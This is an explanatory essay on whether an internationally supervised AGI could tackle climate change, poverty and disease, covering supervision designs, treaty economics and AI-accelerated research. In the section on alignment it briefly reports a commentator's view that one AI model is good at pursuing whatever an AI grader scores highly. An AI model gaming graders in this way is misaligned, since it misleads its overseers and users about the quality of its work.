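# Could an internationally supervised AGI solve climate change, poverty and disease, and what institutions would it need?

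## The proposal and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a set of systems, able to do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Many of the people who build AI, and some who want to regulate it, expect AGI to cure diseases, end poverty and fix the climate. One proposal builds on this expectation and would have many states oversee the system together, instead of one company or government. Its supporters think an internationally supervised AGI would handle global problems better than separate governments and agencies do today.

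Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, planned from its first day to solve intelligence and then "solve everything else", according to the Chinese journalist 程 (2026) in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Jerome Glenn, a futurist who chairs a panel on AGI for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, wants strict international rules for AGI. But Glenn (2026) also lists cures for cancer, the end of poverty and a marked easing of climate change among the gains from well-managed AGI. Some executives have become warier of such claims. Dario Amodei, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "AI will cure cancer" has become a cliché, and that the most accurate criticism of companies like his is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises. The New World, in *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down… OpenAI chief Sam Altman*, reported this alongside an interview in which Sam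 Altman of OpenAI mocked rivals who offer a cure for all disease in return for power over the future. A year earlier, Altman had suggested that enough computing power might let AI find a cure for cancer.

In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit best known for its 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in advanced AI development, asked researchers whether AI can meet the UN's goals on poverty, health, energy and climate, and which global institutions could govern AGI if the world ends up with no AGI project, one or several. The four goals are among the seventeen Sustainable Development Goals that all UN members adopted in 2015 with a deadline of 2030. The institute posed these questions because, as Jones (2024) explained in *Realising Aspirational Futures*, promises to "eliminate poverty" or "cure diseases" help to drive a corporate race towards more powerful systems,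 while it remains unclear what capabilities those benefits would require. Researchers who took the first question had to pick a single target, analyse AI's effect on it so far, and project whether AI would speed progress, slow it or make no difference by 2030.

That July, the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced sixteen grants of $15,000, ten for work on the UN goals and six for institutional designs. The designs included a global agency to manage AGI projects, a treaty against misaligned AGI and a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory funded jointly by many states. Emilia Javorsky, who directed the programme, said in the announcement that systems built for specific problems could already deliver much of AI's benefit, but she gave no figures. If she is right, the case for AGI is somewhat weaker, because there is less reason to accept the risks of a general system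 when narrower tools can beat a disease.

### What counts as AGI

Writers use "AGI" for different levels of ability, and what it promises depends on the level. OpenAI's long-standing goal, as quoted in Franzen's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Future of Life Institute used two definitions in the same round of grants. Jones used the term for a system that outperforms human experts at non-physical tasks across a wide range of domains. The full text of the second call, *Call for proposed designs for global institutions governing AI*, has a stricter definition, under which the system must outperform every human at a wide range of such tasks.

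The philosopher William MacAskill sets a higher bar than OpenAI, whose definition requires only "most" tasks. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people at any level of expertise can do, and do them more cheaply than those people. A system that could design a malaria vaccine but cost more to run than the team it replaced would not qualify. The definition does not exempt physical work. MacAskill notes that his bar is much higher than the one some people have in mind. A system that met it could do nearly every job in a health ministry for less money, which makes the promised benefits easier to believe. It would still lack what labour cannot supply, such as a government's permission or a village's trust.

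Claims that AGI has arrived depend on the same choice. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said outright that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition or a test. Hassabis, by contrast, told an interviewer in October that AGI was two or three years off. His test is whether a system given only scientific knowledge from before 1901 can derive Einstein's 1905 papers unaided.

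Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans, and human organisations, in nearly every intellectual task. People also disagree about whether it already exists. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that Musk declared in November 2026 that superintelligence had come, and that the AI scientist Yann LeCun replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. The step from AGI to superintelligence may matter more to a supervisor than the arrival of AGI. Glenn compares AGI to a teenager, over whom parents keep some control, and superintelligence to an adult, over whom they have none. MacAskill expects his international project to continue from AGI to superintelligence, so a body designed to oversee AGI could soon face something harder to oversee.

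Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. More capability does not guarantee it. The commentator thezvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's model of November 2026 solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted, and that it is good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will score highly. This is one writer's judgement of one model, but such a gap between capability and alignment would be serious in a system that managed a health budget.

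A supervisor can physically hold two things, model weights and compute. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has them can run the model, and Biometric Update points out in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* that a company cannot recall weights that have left its control. Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI. Fried reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to train Astra. MacAskill's plan depends on both weights and compute. It would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding states, and it would give the leaders of each founding state access to kill switches in the data centres.

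### Four roles for the system

To optimise is to push a chosen measure as far as the constraints allow. Applied to global problems, the word can mean four quite different jobs, as a malaria programme illustrates. The UN counts malaria among the targets that are "in the red", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Call for proposals evaluating the impact of AI*. Suppose several neighbouring countries run a joint programme against malaria and bring in an AGI.

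As a research workforce, the system produces knowledge for people to test and use. It designs vaccine candidates, looks for insecticides that still kill resistant mosquitoes, and drafts trial plans. Regulators decide what to approve, and ministries decide what to buy. A bad idea wastes time and money, but a well-run trial is likely to expose it before the programme adopts it.

An AGI adviser is more closely involved in decisions. For example, it might read clinic reports and rainfall data each week and recommend which districts should get bed nets before the rains. The programme's director can refuse, but this safeguard depends on her ability to check the advice. If she has neither the time nor the data to do so, the system in practice makes the decision.

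A system that controls the budget can shift funds from nets to drugs, or from one country to its neighbour, without anyone approving each payment. Its objective, the measure of success it works to increase, then directly affects who receives money. If the objective is to prevent as many deaths as possible per dollar, remote villages, where each life costs more to save, may get nothing. The member countries have to decide in advance whether they accept that.

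An authority issues decisions that bind others, including governments. It might order all member countries to withdraw a drug on the same day to slow the spread of resistance, and a health minister who disagreed would have to comply. Binding orders can succeed where advice would fail, because a single country that keeps selling the drug can undo the efforts of the rest. But they also take away a choice that governments now make, and a mistaken order would affect every member country at once.

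Success in one role is weak evidence that a system would succeed in another. A system that has found ten good drugs has not shown that it would divide a budget fairly, much less that a parliament should obey it.

### Three kinds of supervision

International supervision means that a body answerable to many states has the power to inspect an AI system, approve its uses, correct it and stop it. The body could supervise the system from outside, own part of it or operate it.

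Under outside inspection, a company or a national government keeps the system and an international body checks it. In September 2026 a group of leaders asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), does not ask for international ownership. Glenn wants international certification of AGI and a study of whether to create a UN agency, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as a rough model. For the malaria programme, inspectors could certify a model as safe and later withdraw the certificate, but its owner would still decide whether to spend any compute on malaria.

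Joint ownership gives states a say in that choice. MacAskill defines an international AGI project as one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee, and he models his version on Intelsat, which several states set up to run communications satellites. Members would invest in the project and vote in proportion to their shares, so those with enough votes could direct the system towards malaria. His proposed founders are the United States, with just over half of the votes, and eight other rich countries, none of which has a heavy malaria burden. Non-members that agreed to stop training frontier models would receive cheap, restricted access and some equity. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but he proposes it because he doubts that anything broader is feasible.

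Under direct command, the international body itself runs the system and sets its tasks. The institute's second call raised this possibility for a world with a single AGI, which a new global institution might take over as soon as it was built. The body could then immediately assign the system to malaria or to any other task.

How much supervision the programme needs depends on the system's role. Inspection may be enough for a research workforce, because people test its results anyway. If the system acted as an authority and were only inspected, a private owner would be issuing orders to governments. Stopping the system also does more harm as its role grows. Shutting down a research system delays a vaccine, whereas shutting down an allocator in the rainy season holds up payments for drugs. Something similar has happened with commercial models. Biometric Update reports that in June 2026 the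 US government required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, and that the company disabled both for all users for 18 days because it could not verify nationality in real time. A health ministry outside the US that relied on either model for advice would have lost access because of a foreign government's order.

### The argument in six premises

Put in order, the case for an internationally supervised AGI runs as follows:

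1. Climate change, poverty and disease persist for want of knowledge, good allocation of resources or coordination between states.
2. AI could supply what is missing.
3. People can give the system an acceptable objective.
4. States can build a competent international body to oversee it.
5. That body can supervise legitimately, which means having the right to make binding decisions as well as the skill to make them.
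6. States can contain the danger of concentrated power.

The account of why the problems persist is easy to accept too quickly. A malaria programme may lack a good vaccine, send its nets to the wrong districts or fail to get neighbours to act together, and an AGI might help with any of these. It may also falter because officials profit from counterfeit drugs, or because a government does not want to serve a hostile region. These are conflicts of interest, which better information does not resolve. The Future of Life Institute allowed for this possibility in its first call, when it asked whether the obstacles might be coordination problems or "sociological puzzles" rather than technological shortcomings.

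Each of the later premises can also fail while the others hold. For example, a body's competence does not guarantee its legitimacy, or the reverse. If each of the six premises were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the chance that all six hold would be about 26 per cent (0.8⁶). They are surely not independent, since a body that many states trust would find it easier to attract staff and agree on an objective, so the figure only illustrates how quickly modest doubts add up. AGI as an authority requires all six premises in full. AGI as a research workforce requires little from the premise about legitimacy, because each government can still refuse what the research offers, but whoever holds the weights could still have a dangerous concentration of power.

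As of December 2026, no international body owns or commands a frontier system, meaning one of the most capable models of its day. Companies own and command these systems, and they also largely hold the power to stop developing them. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Alibaba released eight new models between them in November. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), all eight are closed, so customers can use them but cannot download the weights. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and recently resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Governments are still discussing what an international body might do. The original signatories of the September statement included the leaders of Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore but nobody from the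 United States or China, and in November the UN Secretary-General was still urging states to agree on a framework with independent oversight by 2027, as The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The political scientist Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, sees little hope for now that the United States and China will sign a binding treaty even on the pace of AI development, a far smaller commitment than joint command of an AGI.

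## Why states undersupply global public goods

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. In a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, Whiteside (2009) uses the classic example of a lighthouse, whose light warns every passing ship. The benefits of a global public good, such as a stable climate or a world without smallpox, cross borders, and no country can be excluded from them.

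This creates a temptation to free-ride, or enjoy the good while others pay for it. A national government deals with free-riding at home by taxing people, but no international body can tax states. According to an FAO text on environmental treaties, national self-interest will produce too little protection of shared resources, but countries also have a reason to invent institutions that help them cooperate, since every country could gain if all did. How well those institutions work depends a great deal on the kind of good.

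### How contributions add up

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that separate contributions to a public good can combine in different ways. The economists Todd Sandler and Scott Barrett later applied the idea to relations between states. If three countries make efforts of 3, 5 and 9, the amount supplied may be the total (17), the smallest effort (3) or the largest (9), depending on the good.

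For some global public goods, the world gets the sum of every country's efforts. Cutting emissions is one example, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. A country that cuts a tonne bears the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, so it is strongly tempted to free-ride on other countries' cuts.

Eradicating a disease depends on the weakest link, the country that does least, because the disease can survive there and spread again. If one country's effort is 3 and another's is 9, the world gets 3, and the stronger country's extra effort is wasted unless it goes to help the weaker one. Free-riding is less of a problem here because a country that holds back also denies itself the benefits of eradication. Usually the problem is that the weakest country is too poor or at war, or that its neighbours doubt it will finish and so see no point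 in finishing themselves.

Inventing a vaccine depends on the single best effort. Once one laboratory has a vaccine that works, the others' attempts add little. *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) gives deflecting an asteroid as another example. A single rich state might well pay for the whole effort, because the loss it would avoid is so large.

*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) argues that these goods call for different institutions. A weakest-link good needs a way to get money and skills to the country furthest behind, whereas a best-effort good needs a capable team and someone willing to fund it. An AGI that designed a vaccine would supply a best-effort good, but countries would still have to provide weakest-link goods, such as vaccinating people in a war zone.

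### Poverty is mainly a matter of distribution

Poverty fits this scheme badly because an income is a private good. When a family receives $100, nobody else can spend it, and a government can easily give it to one family and refuse it to another. According to the United Nations' *Extended Report 2026 Goal 1* (2026), some 826 million people, about 10 per cent of the world's population, live in extreme poverty. The current line is $3.00 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. Even if all these people had no income, bringing them up to the line would take about $900 billion a year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output. The real shortfall is far smaller, because nearly all of them have some income. The world therefore has the resources to close the gap, although delivery would cost extra and a transfer does not build an economy.

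The money is missing mainly because no government is both able and willing to provide it. Official development assistance fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to the United Nations' *For over a decade, the Sustainable Development Goals have delivered results* (2026). Some of this may be free-riding among donors, since governments that want less poverty abroad can each wait for the others to pay. But a government that does not care about foreign poverty is not free-riding, and a better-designed treaty would offer it nothing it wants.

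Public goods help the poor indirectly. Disease control keeps people at work, and a new drought-resistant seed can spread from farm to farm. Barrett devotes a chapter to whether global public goods help poor states. These goods seem more likely to help when the poor can use them, which depends on who pays for the clinic or the seed.

### A treaty among ten countries

States find it especially hard to cooperate on climate change. Barrett (1999) placed it, along with tuna overfishing and ozone depletion, among the problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by looking after itself but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. No third party can enforce a treaty between states, as Barrett (1994) stressed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, so that no member gains by leaving and no outsider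 gains by joining.

A simple version of Barrett's model has ten identical countries, each of which can cut its emissions or not. A country that cuts pays a cost of 5.5 and gives each of the ten countries, itself included, a benefit of 1.

A country has no incentive to cut alone, because it would pay 5.5 to gain 1. If all ten cut, each pays 5.5 and receives 10, for a net gain of 4.5 per country and 45 in total.

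Now suppose all ten countries have signed a treaty and one considers leaving. The other nine would carry on cutting, because each would still get 9 for a cost of 5.5. The country that left would also get 9 but pay nothing, which is twice the 4.5 it had as a member, so it leaves. A second country then has the same incentive to leave, followed by a third and a fourth.

Countries stop leaving when six members remain, because the treaty would collapse if one more left. Each of the six gets 6 and pays 5.5, a gain of 0.5. With only five members, each would get 5 for a cost of 5.5, so they would give up the treaty and every country, including the one that had left, would get nothing. The four outsiders have no reason to join, since each receives 6 for free and would gain only 1.5 as a seventh member. Together the six members gain 3 and the four outsiders gain 24, for a total of 27 out of a possible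 45.

Cheaper technology for cutting emissions can leave the world worse off, because it can shrink the stable treaty. Suppose the cost of cutting falls from 5.5 to 2.5. If all ten countries cut, the total gain is now 75. But three members are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, because each gets 3 for a cost of 2.5. With four members, any one of them could leave knowing that the other three would carry on, so the stable treaty shrinks to three. Its members gain 1.5 between them and the seven outsiders gain 21. The total is 22.5, which is less than the world gained when cutting cost 5.5.

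| Cost of cutting | Countries that cut | Total gain | Total if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 92 | 92 |

Once the cost drops below 1, a country that cuts emissions gains more than it pays, whatever the others do, so all ten act without needing a treaty. A plan that relies on AI to make clean energy cheaper could therefore leave the free-riding in place if the cost falls a lot but stays above 1.

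The problem gets worse as the number of countries grows. With a hundred countries and a cost of 5.5 per contributing country, the stable treaty still has only six members, and it achieves a total net benefit of 567 out of a possible 9,450. Barrett's 1994 paper also models countries that interact repeatedly and can punish one another, and this version too suggests that such treaties can do little.

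The model leaves out a lot. Real countries differ in size, and a big one keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts. The G20 produces three-quarters of global emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), so a treaty would not need two hundred keen members. Governments can also make partial cuts. And they can change the payoffs, which is probably the most useful thing a treaty can do. In the example with a cost of 5.5, an outsider saves 4.5 by staying out. If members refused to trade with outsiders, and each outsider lost more than 4.5 as a result, every outsider would join. Members could also pay outsiders to join. A seventh member would bring the existing six a combined benefit of 6, so they could pay it the 4.5 it would need, although countries might then hold out in the hope of being paid too.

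### Smallpox, the ozone layer and Covid-19 vaccines

Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, and it succeeded. The World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign in 1967, doctors found the last natural case in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease gone in 1980. The WHO's official history puts the cost at roughly $300 million. Foreign donors paid about a third, and the countries where smallpox was still spreading paid the rest. Before the campaign, smallpox cost the world more than $1 billion a year, including what rich countries spent on vaccinating their own people. Yet the World Health Assembly approved the campaign's budget in 1966 by only two votes, and the campaign was short of money to the end.

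Smallpox eradication fits the theory fairly well, since rich states had a selfish reason to eliminate the disease abroad. Its success also owed much to the virus, which has no animal host and causes an easily recognised rash, and to a vaccine that was cheap and withstood heat. Malaria has none of these advantages, and the WHO tried and failed to eradicate it in the 1950s and 1960s.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best case for treaties. The ozone layer is a total-effort good, like the climate, so the model predicts heavy free-riding. But the largest user, the United States, stood to gain even by acting alone. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1.3 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted.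 Treaty members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs. Every UN member eventually joined. Climate negotiators cannot easily copy this, because industry used the ozone-destroying chemicals in a limited range of products and soon had substitutes, whereas nearly every product takes energy to make.

Covid-19 vaccines show that a best effort can succeed without its benefits reaching every country in time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and companies had working vaccines within the year. Although the knowledge could be shared without limit, each dose could protect only one person. COVAX, a scheme run by the WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and others, was meant to buy doses for all countries and share them out. It aimed to deliver two billion by the end of 2021 but delivered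 fewer than half that number. Rich governments had bought directly from manufacturers, often several times what their populations needed, and India, where COVAX's main supplier was based, held back exports during its own outbreak. Better science would not have changed which countries got doses first. COVAX did eventually deliver nearly two billion doses before it closed at the end of 2023, but many of them came too late for the worst waves.

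Governments are still arguing about that queue. They adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left out its hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the products made from them. Poorer countries want a guarantee that they will receive the drugs and vaccines developed from samples they share, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026), while richer countries want the data to reach scientists quickly. Some countries propose a closed database, open only to users who sign a contract with the WHO. This would in effect make a public good excludable, because exclusion is the only leverage these countries have. Nine rounds of talks since July 2025 have produced no agreement on the annex, as news.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reported, and further rounds will follow between January and March.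 WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) announced in November that the new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027. Until then no country can ratify the agreement, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026).

### Emissions and development goals in 2026

The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the problem of the shrinking treaty by letting each country choose its own target. Nearly every state joined, but the targets are too weak. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025, about the same as the year before, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the latest assessment by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). The lowest path that still returns warming to 1.5°C by 2100 would need a 45 per cent cut by 2035. Countries' pledges, if all are kept, would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per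 cent. UNEP's summary, as carried in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the 2035 gap at 16 billion tonnes for that path and 6 billion for staying below 2°C. Both figures already assume that countries also fulfil the pledges they made conditional on outside help.

Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and that full delivery of countries' pledges would lower this only to 2.6°C. It also reports that the gap between what countries have promised and what their policies would achieve has narrowed, but largely because the United States left the Paris Agreement and UNEP stopped counting its pledge. According to NDTV, US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, more than any other country's.

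Solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts made when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. Emissions have risen by an average of 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, compared with 1.7 per cent between 1990 and 2015. This is roughly what the model predicts when a technology becomes cheap enough for countries to want it for their own benefit. But emissions from fossil fuels still rose slightly in 2025, and many other ways of cutting emissions don't pay for themselves as clean power can.

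Progress on the Sustainable Development Goals is more mixed. Of the 139 targets for which the United Nations has trend data, 36 per cent are on track or making moderate progress, 49 per cent are moving too slowly and 15 per cent have gone backwards since 2015. The UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, which links researchers, uses a stricter count and expects countries to meet only 16 per cent of the targets by 2030, according to WAME's *Publication of the Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026). The share of people in extreme poverty has fallen by just 3 percentage points since 2015, and the UN expects it still to be about 9 per cent in 2030. Yet new HIV infections fell by 30 per cent between 2015 and 2024, and electricity now reaches 92 per cent of the world's population. Existing institutions can clearly achieve something when governments fund them, but the UN puts the annual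 shortfall in funding for the goals at about $4 trillion.

### The defence of many institutions

The world may not need a single authority to make everyone contribute. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent her career gathering evidence that people can cooperate without one. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she collected cases in which people who shared a pasture, a forest or an irrigation system had managed it for centuries without either a central state or private owners. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule from 1517 let each villager graze only as many cows on the common pasture as he could feed through the winter, and his neighbours could check by counting his cows.

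Ostrom called a system "polycentric" if it had many centres of decision, each with some freedom to make its own rules. Her studies of American police departments in the 1970s found that small and medium-sized forces often served their neighbourhoods better than large ones, although crime laboratories worked better when many forces shared them. She thought overlap between bodies was often useful. If twenty cities try different ways to cut traffic emissions, they can compare results and copy what works, and a bad idea does limited damage, whereas a single global authority that chose the wrong policy would have nothing to compare it with.

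However, Ostrom's evidence comes mostly from small groups. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists the conditions that helped them: few members, clear boundaries, the capacity to monitor and penalties that rise with repeated offences. He adds that many commons lack these conditions. The atmosphere lacks at least the first two. Ostrom recognised this problem when she applied her ideas to climate change in 2009. She argued that cities, regions and firms should start cutting emissions without waiting for a global treaty, because many cuts bring local benefits such as cleaner air. She also accepted that they would have to deal with free-riding and with factories moving to places with looser rules.

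Local action of this kind, like very cheap technology, works because whoever acts benefits immediately. It does much less to bring about emissions cuts that are expensive and have almost no local benefit, such as capturing carbon dioxide from a cement works. A city that pays for that alone is like a country in the ten-country example that pays 5.5 to gain 1.

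## What AI could add to medicine, energy and climate science

Vaccines and cheap solar panels can spread without a treaty, and the aim of using an AGI as a research workforce would be to produce more of both. How much faster it could do so depends on how often a lack of ideas, rather than something else, delays research.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the five to ten years after such a system first exists. He dislikes the term AGI. His definition of powerful AI, which he repeats in *The Adolescence of Technology*, begins with a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Many copies running at once would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

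Amodei means a system that does everything a biologist does, not just data analysis. It would pick a question, design an experiment, have a robot or a graduate student carry it out, read the result and choose the next experiment. He estimates that major discoveries, made about once a year and often new ways to measure or alter living things, drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks enough talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The same few people also tend to make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so copies of the system could pursue them in parallel.

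This argument is reasonable but far from proof, because it is based on ideas that worked and largely leaves out equally clever ones that failed in the laboratory for reasons nobody could have deduced. If most good ideas fail that way, more ideas mostly lengthen the queue for experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reach a similar conclusion about technology as a whole, using a standard model of economic growth:

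growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology already reached and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 reflects duplicated work, so doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. Dividing by A^2.4 reflects the fact that people tend to find the easy ideas first. In the model, research effort that grows by 4 per cent a year keeps technology growing by 1.25 per cent a year.

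To fit a century of progress into a decade, progress has to be ten times as fast. Research effort first has to increase about 21.5-fold, because the rate of progress scales with effort to the power of 0.75, and 21.5^0.75 is 10. Effort then has to grow by 40 per cent a year to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which makes it another 29 times larger after ten years, for a total increase of about 620-fold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after it matches the human total. That is a roughly ten-million-fold increase, which produces more than 300 years of progress in the model.

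Ten million is far more than 620, which seems to leave a large margin for error, but the calculation counts only thinking. To allow for the rest, the paper gives laboratory work and equipment a 30 per cent weight in research effort. If these do not grow at all, thinking has to increase about 7,400-fold, which the paper rounds up to 10,000. This version still assumes that extra thought can make up for missing experiments without limit. A footnote tries a harsher assumption, under which each doubling of effort adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. The ten-million-fold increase then makes technology grow about 13 times as fast as today, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The paper concedes that its case is no longer clear on this assumption.

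They also point out that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation even if medicine did not advance. This makes their headline figure easier to defend, but a poor guide to when patients will get new drugs.

### Where research has to wait

Suppose a drug takes twelve years to develop: four to find a molecule, one to test it in animals, six for human trials and one for approval. An AI that makes the first step ten times faster would cut the total to 8.4 years. It could also work on a hundred molecules at once, which might produce many more drugs in the same time if hospitals could run the extra trials. Choosing better molecules would help at least as much. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and if AI raised that to three in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many medicines.

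Biology limits how quickly a vaccine can be tested. The drug company GSK and its partners tested a tuberculosis vaccine candidate, M72/AS01E, by following about 3,300 infected adults in Kenya, South Africa and Zambia for three years. In that time 26 people who received a placebo developed the disease, compared with 13 who received the vaccine. The trial was slow because few infected people fall ill in any one year, which no computer can change. More funding can shorten such trials somewhat by paying for more participants. The next trial, which began in 2024, enrolled some 20,000 people so that cases would accumulate faster.

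A more effective vaccine can also shorten the trial. Amodei argues that much of the delay in testing drugs comes from treatments that barely work, because only a huge study can detect a small effect. The same is true of vaccines. A trial with two equal groups needs about 90 cases of disease to have a 90 per cent chance of distinguishing a vaccine that halves the risk from one that does nothing. For a vaccine that prevents nine cases in ten, about 12 cases are enough, and a trial of the same size would reach that number in less than a fifth of the time. Regulators would still want to know whether protection lasts and whether rare side effects appear later.

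Regulatory approval also takes time. Amodei notes that regulators cleared the first mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months, and thinks two would have been possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a key American meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. An AI could have prepared the papers on the day of the announcement, but the notice period would still have applied.

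Construction delays progress in energy much as clinical trials do in medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the lead time for a power station or an advanced factory at one to three years, excluding permits. They expect slow permits to matter less over time, because a country that waived them would soon have most of the world's industry. That may be true of solar panel factories, but it is less persuasive for a power line across farmland, which has to be built where people already live.

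Amodei himself doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, thinks he is too cautious and objects that he gives no reason for AI to stop near the level of the best humans. Amodei answers that additional intelligence brings diminishing returns. He is surely right about the M72 trial, since a system a thousand times cleverer than the trial's designers would still have to wait for people to fall ill. But it might find a blood test that predicts who is protected, and regulators might eventually accept that evidence instead of waiting for cases of illness.

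### Early results in medicine and farming

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of the best tests so far of an AI-designed medicine. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Xu and colleagues reported a trial of 71 patients in China, who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The trial mainly tested safety, and with about 18 people in each group, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate molecule, which it had by early 2021, but the results of the 12-week trial came more than three years later.

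*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of human trials, which mainly tests safety. This is well above the usual rate. Four of ten had passed the second phase, which looks for signs that a drug works, and this is about the usual rate. Ten drugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that AI has become good at designing molecules the body tolerates and has not yet been shown to understand disease better than people do.

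In Nairobi, the clinic chain Penda Health gave some of its clinicians an assistant, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes during visits and warned them of likely mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 15 clinics, with and without the tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. But patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they did not feel better afterwards. Most people who visit such a clinic recover anyway, so a study of this size could easily miss a real benefit. OpenAI staff co-wrote the study, which is another reason to want independent trials.

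Weather forecasting suits AI unusually well, because decades of measurements exist to learn from and each forecast can be checked within days or weeks. AI also makes good forecasts much cheaper to produce. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts combined models from Google and the European weather centre, and they correctly predicted a long pause in the rains' advance. In telephone surveys in two states, between 31 and 52 per cent of farmers said they had changed their plans, for example by sowing at a different time. The surveys could not show whether those farmers earned more as a result. Farmers act on forecasts they trust. In an earlier experiment in 250 villages in Telangana, which used a forecast made without AI, farmers who expected an early monsoon and learned that it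 would be late planted roughly a fifth less land.

AI's contribution is harder to identify when people and a model work on the same discovery. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic credited Claude, its AI model, with helping to discover a new enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the time Claude spent on the problem is a poor measure of how quickly AI can make such a discovery, because the group had already done much of the work.

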